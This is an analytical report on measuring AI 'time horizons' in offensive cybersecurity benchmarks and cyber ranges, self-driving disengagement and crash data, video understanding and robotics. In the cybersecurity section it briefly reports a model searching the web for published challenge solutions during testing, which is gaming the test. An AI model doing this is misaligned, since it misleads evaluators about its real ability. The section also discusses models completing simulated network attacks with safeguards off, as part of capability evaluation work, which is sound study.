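The top model in the first study, OpenAI's o4-mini, came out in April 2025, and Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. Going from six minutes to 3.2 hours in those ten months would take five doublings, or one every two months. Neither study found growth that fast. At a doubling time of five months, six minutes would have become 24 minutes, and at 5.7 months, 20 minutes. The 3.2-hour figure is eight to ten times longer. Some of that gap may exist because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex did better than Lyptus's trend predicted, but most of it probably comes from changes in how the researchers measured.

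The human times changed a great deal. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the Lyptus study, gives the range of times for each benchmark, and five of these ranges can be compared with the earlier ones.

| Benchmark | Human times in 2025 | Human times in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (terminal commands) | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash (terminal commands) | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
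| InterCode-CTF (beginners' challenges) | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU CTF (university competitions) | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench (international competitions) | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |

The shortest task time rose on every benchmark, by factors of 2.4 to 27. Lyptus used fewer tasks, so it may have left out some of the quickest. But if the professionals gave longer time estimates for the same challenges, every model's horizon would rise without any improvement in the models.

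The earlier times were probably too short. A first-solve time is how long the fastest team took in a competition that attracts some of the best teams in the world, while METR times ordinary professionals. When a reader raised this, Peters agreed that it could explain much of the gap between his horizons and METR's, because he had also used first-solve times as a guide when estimating the other challenges. First-solve times can also be too long, because a team may work on several challenges at once or leave a hard one until last.

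Test conditions also held the 2025 models back. Peters stopped each attempt after 15 or 25 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command). That is plenty for a beginner's exercise but leaves little room for mistakes on a challenge that takes a person several hours. Such a limit lowers success mainly on long tasks, which shortens the time horizons of the strongest models most.

GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised its limit from two million tokens to ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that the model had failed, so part of the gain may come from a second try.

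The first study also gave each model only one attempt per task. This makes the results noisier, and Peters thinks chance is the most likely reason o4-mini narrowly beat o3, a larger model released the same day. He had few tasks longer than ten minutes, so a few lucky successes could reorder the leading models. But a single attempt is no more likely to understate a horizon than to overstate it, so it cannot account for much of an eightfold difference.

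The challenges are public, and models had almost certainly seen some of them in training, which would have inflated the six-minute figure. Peters also caught a model searching the web for published solutions several times before he restricted its network access. Lyptus used the same public benchmarks, so memorized solutions may have inflated its horizons too.

In November 2025 Peters announced an extension of his study, with Jack Payne, that would address most of these faults. They planned three to five attempts per task, professional time estimates, and the same two benchmarks that appear in the Lyptus study. The three-hour figure is therefore better read as a replacement for the six-minute figure than as a later point on the same trend.

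### Is hacking harder for AI than programming?

In 2025 Peters noted that his six-minute horizon was about a tenth of METR's for software. He suggested that, besides the fast human times, two features of the work might explain the gap. An attacker has to explore for a long time with little sign of whether they are getting closer, and one wrong step can ruin the attempt. Programmers, by contrast, see error messages and can fix mistakes one by one.

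There is less for these explanations to account for in the later figures. Opus 4.6's software horizon of 12 hours is about four times its cyber horizon of 3.2 hours, and METR's confidence interval for the software horizon starts at 5.3 hours. GPT-5.3 Codex's cyber horizon with the larger token budget is 10.5 hours, close to Opus 4.6's software horizon. If cyber tasks are harder for AI than software tasks of the same length, the difference is too small to separate from the effects of timing and budget.

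### How the design changes the growth rate

Both studies of public benchmarks start with GPT-2 and share five benchmarks, but one finds a doubling time since 2019 of about five months, while the other, by Lyptus, finds 9.8 months. They differ mostly on the oldest models. Extrapolating back from a six-minute horizon in June 2025 with a five-month doubling time gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.03 seconds at its full release in November 2019. Lyptus's chart puts GPT-2 at 30 seconds, according to The Decoder, which is nearly a thousand times longer.

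The ranges above suggest that Lyptus lengthened the short tasks more than the long ones, which would raise early horizons most and flatten the trend. This can explain only part of the thousandfold gap. The rest probably comes from extrapolation, since every task in the first study takes a person at least half a second and a horizon of 0.03 seconds is far outside that data.

METR's horizon for GPT-2 on software tasks is two seconds. Growth in the cybersecurity horizon from 30 seconds in late 2019 to 3.2 hours in February 2026 implies a doubling time of about nine months, but starting from two seconds would imply six. The long-run rate therefore depends heavily on the estimate for GPT-2, which could do almost none of the tasks.

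Estimates that begin in 2024 avoid this problem and agree more closely. Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months, and AISI found 4.7 months. AISI's estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Using the same 80% threshold and a similar period, AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results.

AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7 between November and February. If both trends started in late 2024, the two figures are consistent only if horizons went through more than one and a half doublings in those three months. More likely, the November estimate was poor. AISI warns that it fits its trends to few models, and that its earlier estimates used even fewer.

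Using an 80% threshold instead of 50% seems to make little difference to the growth rate, since AISI's November estimate of the doubling time was eight months at both, but it greatly changes the length of the horizon. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, a 50% horizon is about five times as long as an 80% one, so Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would become roughly 80. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. Counting back to that month from Opus 4.6, at one doubling every 5.7 months, gives about an hour and 45 minutes, while counting forward from the hobby project's six minutes in June gives only nine. The two efforts that used professional experts therefore roughly agree, despite having different tasks, and the hobby project is the outlier.

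They also found similar lags between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed ones. Lyptus estimated that the Chinese model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models. At the doubling time Lyptus found, that means a horizon about half as long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for two later models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

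### A horizon at a fixed budget

AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, but acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

No token budget is obviously the right one. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out a long attack from start to finish. Performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget and showed no sign of leveling off. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85 and that the same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, so an attacker would have little reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens.

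A fixed token limit can also hide progress. AISI found that recent models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the gap between them would be wider at a larger budget. Lyptus drew a similar conclusion from its test with ten million tokens and thinks its doubling times understate the pace of progress.

### Models that outran the tasks

In April 2026, two models went well beyond AISI's trend even under the token limit. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so for five of them.

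Six tasks are too few to show how long the horizon has become. A model that solves 80% of tasks that long would still have a 26% chance of solving all six. AISI says it cannot tell whether the two models' results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The jump also appears on other tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one ability score, without using data on how long the tasks take humans. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a seven-month lead means a horizon nearly three times as long as expected.

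Cyber ranges provide longer tasks. No model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, until April 2026. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 completed it in three. AISI did not calculate time horizons from its ranges because it had only two at the time.

The human times for the ranges are also rough. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert 14 hours, while AISI's July 2026 figure is about 20. The steps also vary in length, so counting them doesn't show how much expert time they represent. The best run in the earlier tests completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps represent only about six of the 14 hours (43%).

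Both of the early ranges are also easier than a well-run company's network, and no one defends them. AISI has since built harder ones. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). These results show that success on a single network can rise abruptly from one model to another, but none of the three models was near a 50% success rate. To turn such results into a time horizon, AISI would need many ranges of different lengths, including some that the newest models fail, and experts willing to spend days being timed on each.

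## Self-driving and the distance between interventions

The horizons in mathematics, computer use and cybersecurity depend on a set of separate tasks and how long each one takes a person. For driving, researchers can estimate a horizon from road records alone. A self-driving car takes about as long as a person to make a journey, so the time it drives before something goes wrong is already a task length.

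### From miles to a time horizon

The calculation assumes that failures arrive at a constant rate. A car that has driven for five hours is then no more likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just set off. If m is the mean time between failures, the chance of driving for time t without one is

P(success) = exp(−t/m)

To see why, cut the drive into n short steps. The car fails in each step with probability t/(nm), so it gets through all of them with probability (1 − t/(nm))ⁿ, which approaches exp(−t/m) as n grows. Setting this equal to 1/2 gives

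50% horizon = m × ln 2 ≈ 0.69m

The horizon is shorter than the mean because a few very long drives without a failure pull the mean up. Holmes and Schmitt's half-life curve for Project Euler problems has the same shape.

Suppose people have to take over from a self-driving system once every 200 miles in a city. Engineers call each takeover a disengagement. At 30 mph, the mean time between disengagements, m, is 6.7 hours. The horizon at success rate p is m × ln(1/p), so the 50% horizon is about 4.6 hours. The horizon falls quickly as p approaches 100%.

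| Success rate | Horizon with 200 miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 24 seconds |

If m doubles, every horizon in the table doubles, so the doubling time is the same at any success rate. This calculation also doesn't require assuming a slope, which is one of the main sources of error in METR's benchmark estimates.

But real failure rates vary from road to road. Suppose a car spends half its hours on hard routes, where it fails once an hour on average, and half on easy routes, where it fails once in 100 hours. Pooling all the hours gives a mean of two hours between failures and a horizon of 1.4 hours. But on a route picked at random, the car's chance of success drops to 50% only after about 3.4 hours, because most drives on easy routes go far longer without a failure. Pooled mileage can therefore understate the horizon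 by more than half, even if the records are perfect.

### Tesla's slow trend

METR applied this method to Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, which steers and brakes but needs constant human supervision. Tesla has never published disengagement data, according to Electrek, so METR used a website that combines surveys of Tesla drivers with data from two tracking apps. METR dropped software versions with few miles, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. The average speed is then 40 mph, because the car spends twice as long on the city miles.

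FSD's horizon doubled about every 20 months, the slowest rate in METR's study. That is growth of about 50% a year, while software horizons more than tripled each year between 2019 and 2025.

A horizon can grow slowly and still be long. In July 2025 the tracker showed about 340 miles between critical disengagements for FSD version 13.2.9, according to Fortune (2025). At 40 mph this gives a horizon of 5.9 hours, longer than any model's software horizon at the time. But hours of driving don't build on one another as hours of debugging do, since a new driver could take over at any rest stop. A driving horizon therefore mainly measures how rarely a system makes mistakes.

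### What counts as a failure

Volunteers record problems on the car's screen as they drive. The FSD Community Tracker classes a disengagement as critical if it concerns safety, such as avoiding an accident or stopping the car from running a red light, and as non-critical if the car was only in the wrong lane or being discourteous. A light tap on the accelerator to speed the car up doesn't count as a disengagement.

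The choice between these categories can reverse the trend. In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth extracted the tracker's data up to June 2026, including the share of drives with no critical disengagement and the share with no disengagement of any kind. Under the constant-rate model, the average number of disengagements per drive is minus the logarithm of the share of drives without one. The last column below uses this to estimate the distance between disengagements of any kind.

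| FSD version | Drives with no critical disengagement | Drives with no disengagement | Miles per critical disengagement | Miles per disengagement of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 92.2% | 57.0% | 177 | 26 |
| 12.5 | 93.2% | 74.0% | 273 | 64 |
| 13.2 | 96.5% | 80.2% | 444 | 72 |
| 14.2 | 98.9% | 83.1% | 1,642 | 98 |
| 14.3 | 99.0% | 64.5% | 1,750 | 40 |

Between versions 13.2 and 14.3, the distance between critical disengagements grew fourfold, while the distance between disengagements of any kind fell by almost half. Roth traces the fall to one faulty build, 14.3.2, which brought back needless braking and navigation errors.

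METR acknowledges that drivers may use FSD only where they expect it to work well, which would make the estimated horizon too long. Cautious drivers make it too short when they take over unnecessarily. Miles per critical disengagement also vary by location. Roth found 2,524 in Texas and 345 in California, a sevenfold difference with the same software.

The samples are also small. Electrek put the data for version 13.2.9 at 40,000 miles, which at 340 miles per critical disengagement would include only about 120 disengagements. Version 14.1, which Tesla released to a small group first, appeared to reach 9,300 miles per critical disengagement, but its successor fell to 1,642. Roth attributes the peak to a few unusually smooth drives. If the only evidence were one disengagement in 9,300 miles, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,700 to 370,000 miles.

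### Has driving sped up?

METR's 20-month doubling time predates version 14. Roth later fitted a trend that gives the newest versions the most weight and found a doubling time of 0.97 years. But the fit places version 13.2.9 in mid-2024, and Tesla released it in May 2025, according to Fortune. With the later date, the tracker shows much faster growth after May 2025 than before it. The distance between critical disengagements rose from 128 miles in 2022 to 395 in May 2025, a doubling time of roughly two years. It then rose to 1,950 miles by June 2026, a doubling time of less than six months.

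The trend in the first period agrees with METR's estimate. The trend in the second is as fast as many of the software trends, but it depends mostly on one jump between major versions, which also brought in many new drivers. Roth compared 17 people who had critical disengagements on both versions 13 and 14. Their share of drives without one rose by 1.6 percentage points on average. Starting from the 96.5% in the table, that would not quite double the distance between critical disengagements, while the distance in the tracker as a whole rose fivefold. But the comparison is biased against version 14 because it leaves out everyone who stopped having critical disengagements.

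Forecasts depend heavily on the growth rate. Roth estimates that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, averaged about 30,000 city miles between disengagements when it removed its safety drivers, and that FSD would need a 25-fold improvement to match this. That is 4.6 doublings, which would take until 2028 at the recent rate and until 2034 at METR's rate.

### California's abandoned measure

California seems a better source, because from 2014 it required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements every year. The last reports cover more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025. They are not designed for comparing companies, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Companies test on different roads, and safety drivers must judge when safety requires them to take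 over. A company that moves its tests from quiet suburbs to a busy downtown will probably report more disengagements even if its software has improved.

One company's figures can also change a lot from year to year. Nuro averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025, according to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group. At 30 mph, its horizon would have fallen from 47 hours to 15. Nuro also drove fewer miles in 2025, and it is unclear from the totals whether the software got worse or the tests got harder.

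The largest gap in the data was commercial service. Companies had to report disengagements only for cars they were testing, so the data excluded Waymo's ordinary passenger rides. METR also could not find the Waymo figures it needed, although it thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. METR's driving trend therefore follows only Tesla's product and may not describe the best system available.

California dropped the disengagement reports on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the replacements, which include reports of hard braking during tests and of "vehicle immobilizations". An immobilization is a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it away, in person or remotely. According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026),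 companies with commercial services must also report their mileage and any immobilizations, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. Dividing miles by immobilizations would give a horizon for cars with nobody at the wheel.

### Counting crashes instead

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% less frequent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

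The same formula converts a crash rate into a horizon. The table uses assumed speeds of 40 mph for the Tesla tracker data and 30 mph for the rest.

| What counts as a failure | Miles between failures | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Any disengagement, FSD 14.3 | 40 | 42 minutes |
| Critical disengagement, FSD in June 2026 | 1,950 | 34 hours |
| Injury crash, human drivers | 265,000 | 6,100 hours |
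| Injury crash, Waymo | 1.5 million | 34,000 hours |

By this definition, Waymo's horizon is about 17 years of full-time driving, at about 2,000 hours a year, and a human driver's is about three years. These figures can't be compared with FSD's 34 hours, because most critical disengagements would not have ended in an injury. They also don't measure driving skill alone, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. About half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, in which the other driver may have been to blame.

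Tesla's supervised crash figures don't show how far the software can drive on its own. Roth cites Tesla's figure of one major crash per 5.3 million miles with FSD engaged. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives a US average of one per 660,000 miles. Tesla's figure describes the software and an attentive human together, and the human has already prevented many of the crashes that would have revealed the software's failures.

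Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). This rate looks far worse than the human figures, but companies must report even minor contact that causes damage, while most human crash data come from police reports. Waymo cites a federal estimate that 60% of human crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police.

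### Failures that cause no crash

On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes a video of a Waymo car trying to get past a police traffic break. The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

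*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo, nobody was hurt and no cars collided. The incidents would therefore not appear in Waymo's crash statistics, although driving into an area where people are working is a serious failure. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways.

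The fault had also persisted despite attempts to fix it. Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June because they might drive into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

Such failures don't occur at a constant rate. Cars running the same software tend to fail in the same unusual situation, as the three cars on US 101 did. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. An average over millions of ordinary miles would be little help in predicting a day like that.

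### Driverless but not without help

A car can drive without a human at the wheel if it can always reach a safe state by itself. It may still need advice about how to continue, for example when a blocked street has no obvious way around. A supervised Tesla can need its driver within a second, while a driverless car that has stopped safely can wait for help. Aurora designs its driverless trucks to pull off the road or make another safe maneuver if no remote worker answers, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

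In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drove more than four million miles a week. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the assistants answer questions from the cars and never drive them. The staffing is consistent with this, since it allows at most about five minutes of human attention per hour of driving. At 30 mph, four million miles take about 133,000 hours, and 70 people on duty around the clock provide about 12,000 hours a week.

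Five minutes could still cover many requests, since Waymo says that most take only seconds. If each took 30 seconds, there could be up to ten an hour. At that rate, a horizon that counted every request as a failure would be about four minutes. Counting them all would be too harsh, because Waymo says in a letter accompanying Interiano's that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. The true frequency is unknown. Seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose it to US Senator Edward J. Markey, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

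Remote help can also cause failures. The senator's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. Stopping is not always harmless. During the San Francisco power cut, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

### Why 50% is far too low

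A 50% horizon is useful for software because a person can check a failed attempt, discard it and try again, but a car crash can't be undone. A robotaxi company also runs so many trips that even rare failures happen often. Waymo drives four million miles a week over 400,000 rides, or about ten miles per ride. At FSD's June 2026 rate of one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, a service of that size would complete 99.5% of its rides without one but still have about 2,000 critical disengagements a week.

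Human drivers set a much higher standard. By Waymo's benchmark, they would complete about 99.996% of ten-mile rides without an injury crash. To show with 95% confidence that its system has injury crashes less often than people do, a company would need about 800,000 miles without one, roughly the total distance Tesla's robotaxis had covered by mid-January 2026. For crashes with serious injuries, it would need about 14 million miles.

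## Video understanding

In its July 2025 comparison, METR tried using a video's length as the human time for questions about it, since an hour-long film takes an hour to watch. Models' success depended too weakly on video length to meet METR's cut-off for the slope β, so METR published no video horizon.

### Video length, relevant footage and answering time

A viewer rarely needs the whole video to answer a question about it. *Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) has 2,700 multiple-choice questions about 900 YouTube videos. For a sample of the questions, annotators marked the smallest set of clips needed to convince a person that the answer was right. *CG-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has 12,129 questions, and annotators marked the relevant footage for all of them.

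| Videos | Average length | Footage needed per question |
|---|---|---|
| Video-MME, short | 1.4 minutes | 26 seconds (median) |
| Video-MME, medium | 9.4 minutes | 2.7 minutes (median) |
| Video-MME, long | 40 minutes | 15 minutes (median) |
| CG-Bench | 27 minutes | 23 seconds (mean) |

The long Video-MME videos are one and a half times as long as those in CG-Bench, but answering the Video-MME questions requires watching almost 40 times as much footage.

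The time a person needs to answer a question about a video can be much shorter than the video and much longer than the relevant footage. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) collected 103 videos, averaging 68 minutes, for *LVBench*. A person with a video player could answer one of their sample questions, "What happened at 29:30?", in well under a minute. Another asks what revenue growth a firm reported at a conference. The figure may be on screen for only a few seconds, but finding it could mean skimming most of the recording.

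### Scores that barely fall

On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for those of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated that its success rate would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. OpenAI's o3, released a year after these tests, had a time horizon of less than two hours on software tasks.

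Short and long videos give quite different horizons for the same model, so video length doesn't work as a task length. The last column below uses METR's usual slope of 0.6 and corrects for guessing among four options.

| Video-MME group | Gemini 1.5 Pro's score | Horizon from this group alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 81.7% | 5 minutes |
| Medium | 74.3% | 20 minutes |
| Long | 67.4% | 54 minutes |

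Fitting the slope instead of assuming it gives a value below 0.2, which makes the horizon sensitive to minor choices. A curve through the short and long groups reaches 50% at about 1,000 minutes without the correction for guessing and at about 110 minutes with it. Subtitles raised the model's scores on those groups to 84.5% and 77.4%, which moves the 50% point of the uncorrected curve to about 200 days of video.

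A model can also score above 50% on long videos without following them. OpenAI's GPT-4V got 53.5% of the questions about long videos right from only ten still images per video, which is one every four minutes for a 40-minute video.

Fu and colleagues found that every model they tested did worse on longer videos, and they give three reasons. The long videos had a higher proportion of reasoning questions, many models saw fewer images per minute of video, and models have trouble using very long inputs. The first two reasons concern the mix of questions and how much of the video the models saw, so even the shallow slope may overstate the effect of length itself.

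Other benchmarks show a similarly weak relation between video length and model performance. LongVideoBench has videos from eight seconds to an hour long, and METR notes that GPT-4o's score fell by only about 10 points from the shortest group to the longest. Models usually did worse on videos of 8 to 15 seconds than on those of 15 to 60 seconds. METR also found that video length barely affected success on LVBench.

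Differences between question sets can affect scores much more than video length does. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.4% on the long videos in Video-MME but only 33.1% on LVBench, where guessing gives 25%, even though the LVBench videos are less than twice as long. Some of the gap may exist because the public version of the model accepted at most an hour of video.

### Counting only the relevant footage

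Irrelevant footage might obscure a real relation between length and difficulty, so METR ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,000 CG-Bench questions and compared its success rate with the length of the footage marked as relevant. The success rate fell by an estimated 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of that length (95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3). With a slope of 0.6 and CG-Bench's average of about seven answer options, it would have fallen by about 12 points per doubling.

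This test covers one weak model, and two opposite effects could have canceled out, because longer passages may be harder to understand but easier to find. Models usually receive a sample of still images instead of the whole video. Chen and colleagues gave the leading models 128 images per video, or about one every 13 seconds for an average video. At that rate, a five-second event can fall between two images, while a one-minute event will appear in several.

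On LVBench, questions that need more footage are easier for strong models. *WorldMM* (Yeo, Kim et al., 2025) sorted the benchmark's questions by how much footage annotators had marked as necessary.

| Footage needed | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 59.1% | 57.1% |
| 30 seconds to 5 minutes | 59.1% | 52.2% |
| Over 5 minutes | 69.1% | 65.2% |

The last group has about 200 questions, enough that GPT-5's ten-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. No time horizon can describe such results, because METR's formula assumes that success falls as tasks get longer.

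The test conditions affected scores about as much as the amount of footage did. Yeo and colleagues gave each model at most 768 images per video, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.0% overall. Wang and colleagues gave models one image per second where they could, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.4%.

### Why a longer video need not be harder

METR suggests that answering a question about a longer video doesn't take more steps. By contrast, a long software task usually has more steps than a short one, and each step is another chance to fail. A model with a 95% chance of getting each step right completes a five-step task 77% of the time and a 50-step task 8% of the time. Answering a question about a video may take five steps whether the video lasts six minutes or an hour. Finding the right moments takes more searching in the longer video, but the reasoning afterwards is the same.

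Video-MME's questions are consistent with this explanation. They average 11.5 words for short videos and 14.5 for long ones, while the subtitles grow from about 200 words to 6,500. *Perception Test 2025* (Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) found that the hardest questions on another benchmark, the Perception Test, were about physics and abstraction, a category that includes counting. Memory questions gave the best models little trouble, because those models can keep every image of the short clips available while they answer.

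Testing the explanation directly would require questions with different numbers of steps about videos of similar length. *LongVidSearch* (2026) has suitable data. Its videos average 26 minutes, and it groups questions by whether they need two, three or four steps. If METR is right, models' success rates should fall as the number of steps increases and hardly change with the length of the video.

### Price as another failed substitute

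Pay is another plausible stand-in for human time, since clients generally pay more for bigger jobs. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs with known prices, METR found no significant correlation between a job's price range and the success of OpenAI's o1. This surprised METR because the jobs require much the same skills as its own software tasks, where human time does predict success.

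METR did not explain the result. Prices may partly reflect urgency or a client's budget, and a tedious job can be expensive without being difficult. METR advises against calculating a "task value horizon" from such data and recommends reporting either the share of the available money that a model earns or its average score.

Neither failure shows that human time itself is a bad measure for these tasks. METR notes that the time people take to answer video questions might predict success on them better than video length does, but it could not find any records of those times.

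### From three-minute clips to month-long recordings

In 2023, a leading test of long-video understanding used three-minute clips. By mid-2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in up to ten hours of video, according to Wang and colleagues. But it scored 33.1% on LVBench, where it often couldn't answer questions about a single hour of video. Gemini 2.5 Pro doubled that score a year later, which was still below the 94.4% that people scored.

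AI systems have made similar progress on the Perception Test's questions about hour-long videos. Heyward and colleagues report that the best entry in 2025 got 78.0%, nearly twice the best score of 2024, while people got 99.6%. Both leading entries had Gemini 2.5 Pro write descriptions of short segments and then reason over the text. There are only 59 of these questions, so 78% is about 46 correct answers.

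Recordings soon became too long for a model to process at once. *AVA* (2025) introduced eight videos of more than ten hours each, some of them made by joining shorter clips. For EgoLife, six people lived together for a week and wore glasses that recorded what they saw. *Agentic Very Long Video Understanding* (2026) describes EgoLifeQA, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions about one participant's week. A typical question is who used the screwdriver first.

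GPT-5 answered 48.6% of the EgoLifeQA questions correctly in tests by Yeo and colleagues. Its input included at most 768 images, or about one every three and a half minutes over the full 44 hours, and no speech.

Yeo and colleagues then built GPT-5 a searchable memory called WorldMM. It stores text descriptions of each 30-second segment and of longer stretches of up to an hour, along with the images and separate notes on people's habits and relationships. To answer a question, GPT-5 searches this memory up to five times and reads only what it finds. Its score rose to 65.6%. Some of the gain may come from speech, because the descriptions drew on transcripts that GPT-5 did not have when working alone.

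The length of test videos increased from three minutes in 2023 to 44 hours in late 2025, which is nearly ten doublings, or about one every three months. That is close to the growth rates in software and mathematics, but it mostly reflects which recordings researchers chose rather than the models' ability. A model can attempt a question about a recording of almost any length if it sees one image every few minutes or searches a written summary.

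Test recordings became even longer in 2026. *MM-Lifelong*, one of the benchmarks used in *Searching Ultra-Long Videos with Decision Models* (2026), contains 181 hours of video at day, week and month scales. *EgoMonth* (2026) has 1,443 questions about month-long recordings from body-worn cameras.

### Combining events across hours

Some newer questions require several pieces of evidence, which should make them harder for the reason METR gives. EgoMemReason, also based on the EgoLife recordings, has 500 questions about the order of events, how often something happened, or how an object changed. According to *Searching Ultra-Long Videos with Decision Models*, answering one requires 5.1 separate video segments on average. The evidence for an *EgoMonth* question can come from recordings made on different days. *TraceAV-Bench* (2026) tests multi-step reasoning over sound and pictures, using 578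 videos that average 35 minutes.

There is still little evidence that length predicts difficulty on such questions. In EgoLifeQA, questions about habits depend on behavior repeated over days, while questions about objects often concern one event. WorldMM scored 75.4% on the habit questions and 62.4% on the object questions, while GPT-5 on its own scored about the same on both. But only 61 questions are about habits, and the two groups differ in more than the time they span.

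EgoLifeQA could provide a better test. Each question is set at a specific time during the week, and a model may use only what was recorded before then, which ranges from 0.2 to 51.9 hours. This range covers eight doublings within one set of questions. Annotators also marked where in the recording the answer appears, so researchers could separate the effect of a longer recording from that of an event further back in time.

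A question that takes one person hours may not be a long task in METR's sense, because people may be able to divide the work. A thousand people looking for a lost screwdriver in 44 hours of video could each watch less than three minutes. Following one of several identical cups as someone keeps rearranging them is harder to divide, because each viewer would need to know where the previous viewer last saw the right cup.

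*VideoOdyssey* (2026) comes closer to this idea of length. Its annotators recorded how much video a person must watch continuously to answer each question, for 1,664 questions about pictures alone and 1,141 that also involve sound. This measure leaves out scattered clips that could be divided among several people. But the length of the footage can still differ from the time a person spends on it, because they may watch a difficult passage several times or play an easy one at double speed.

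No one appears to have published how long people take to answer questions about long videos. Benchmark papers usually report only how many questions people get right. *TimeBlind* (2026) reports two to three minutes per item, but that is for reviewers checking the quality of the questions. To estimate a video horizon, researchers would need to time people using the same recordings and search tools as the models, then check whether models fail more often on questions that take people longer.

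## Robots and physical work

Unlike a model answering questions about a video, a robot has to move, and each movement changes the scene it faces next. METR's cross-domain study included one robotics benchmark, RLBench, in which a simulated arm handles objects. METR used the 18 RLBench tasks that researchers normally test on, treated the length of the recorded demonstrations as the human completion time, and took the scores from a public leaderboard. An appendix describes this method, but the text of the study gives no time horizon for robotics.

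### What RLBench can measure

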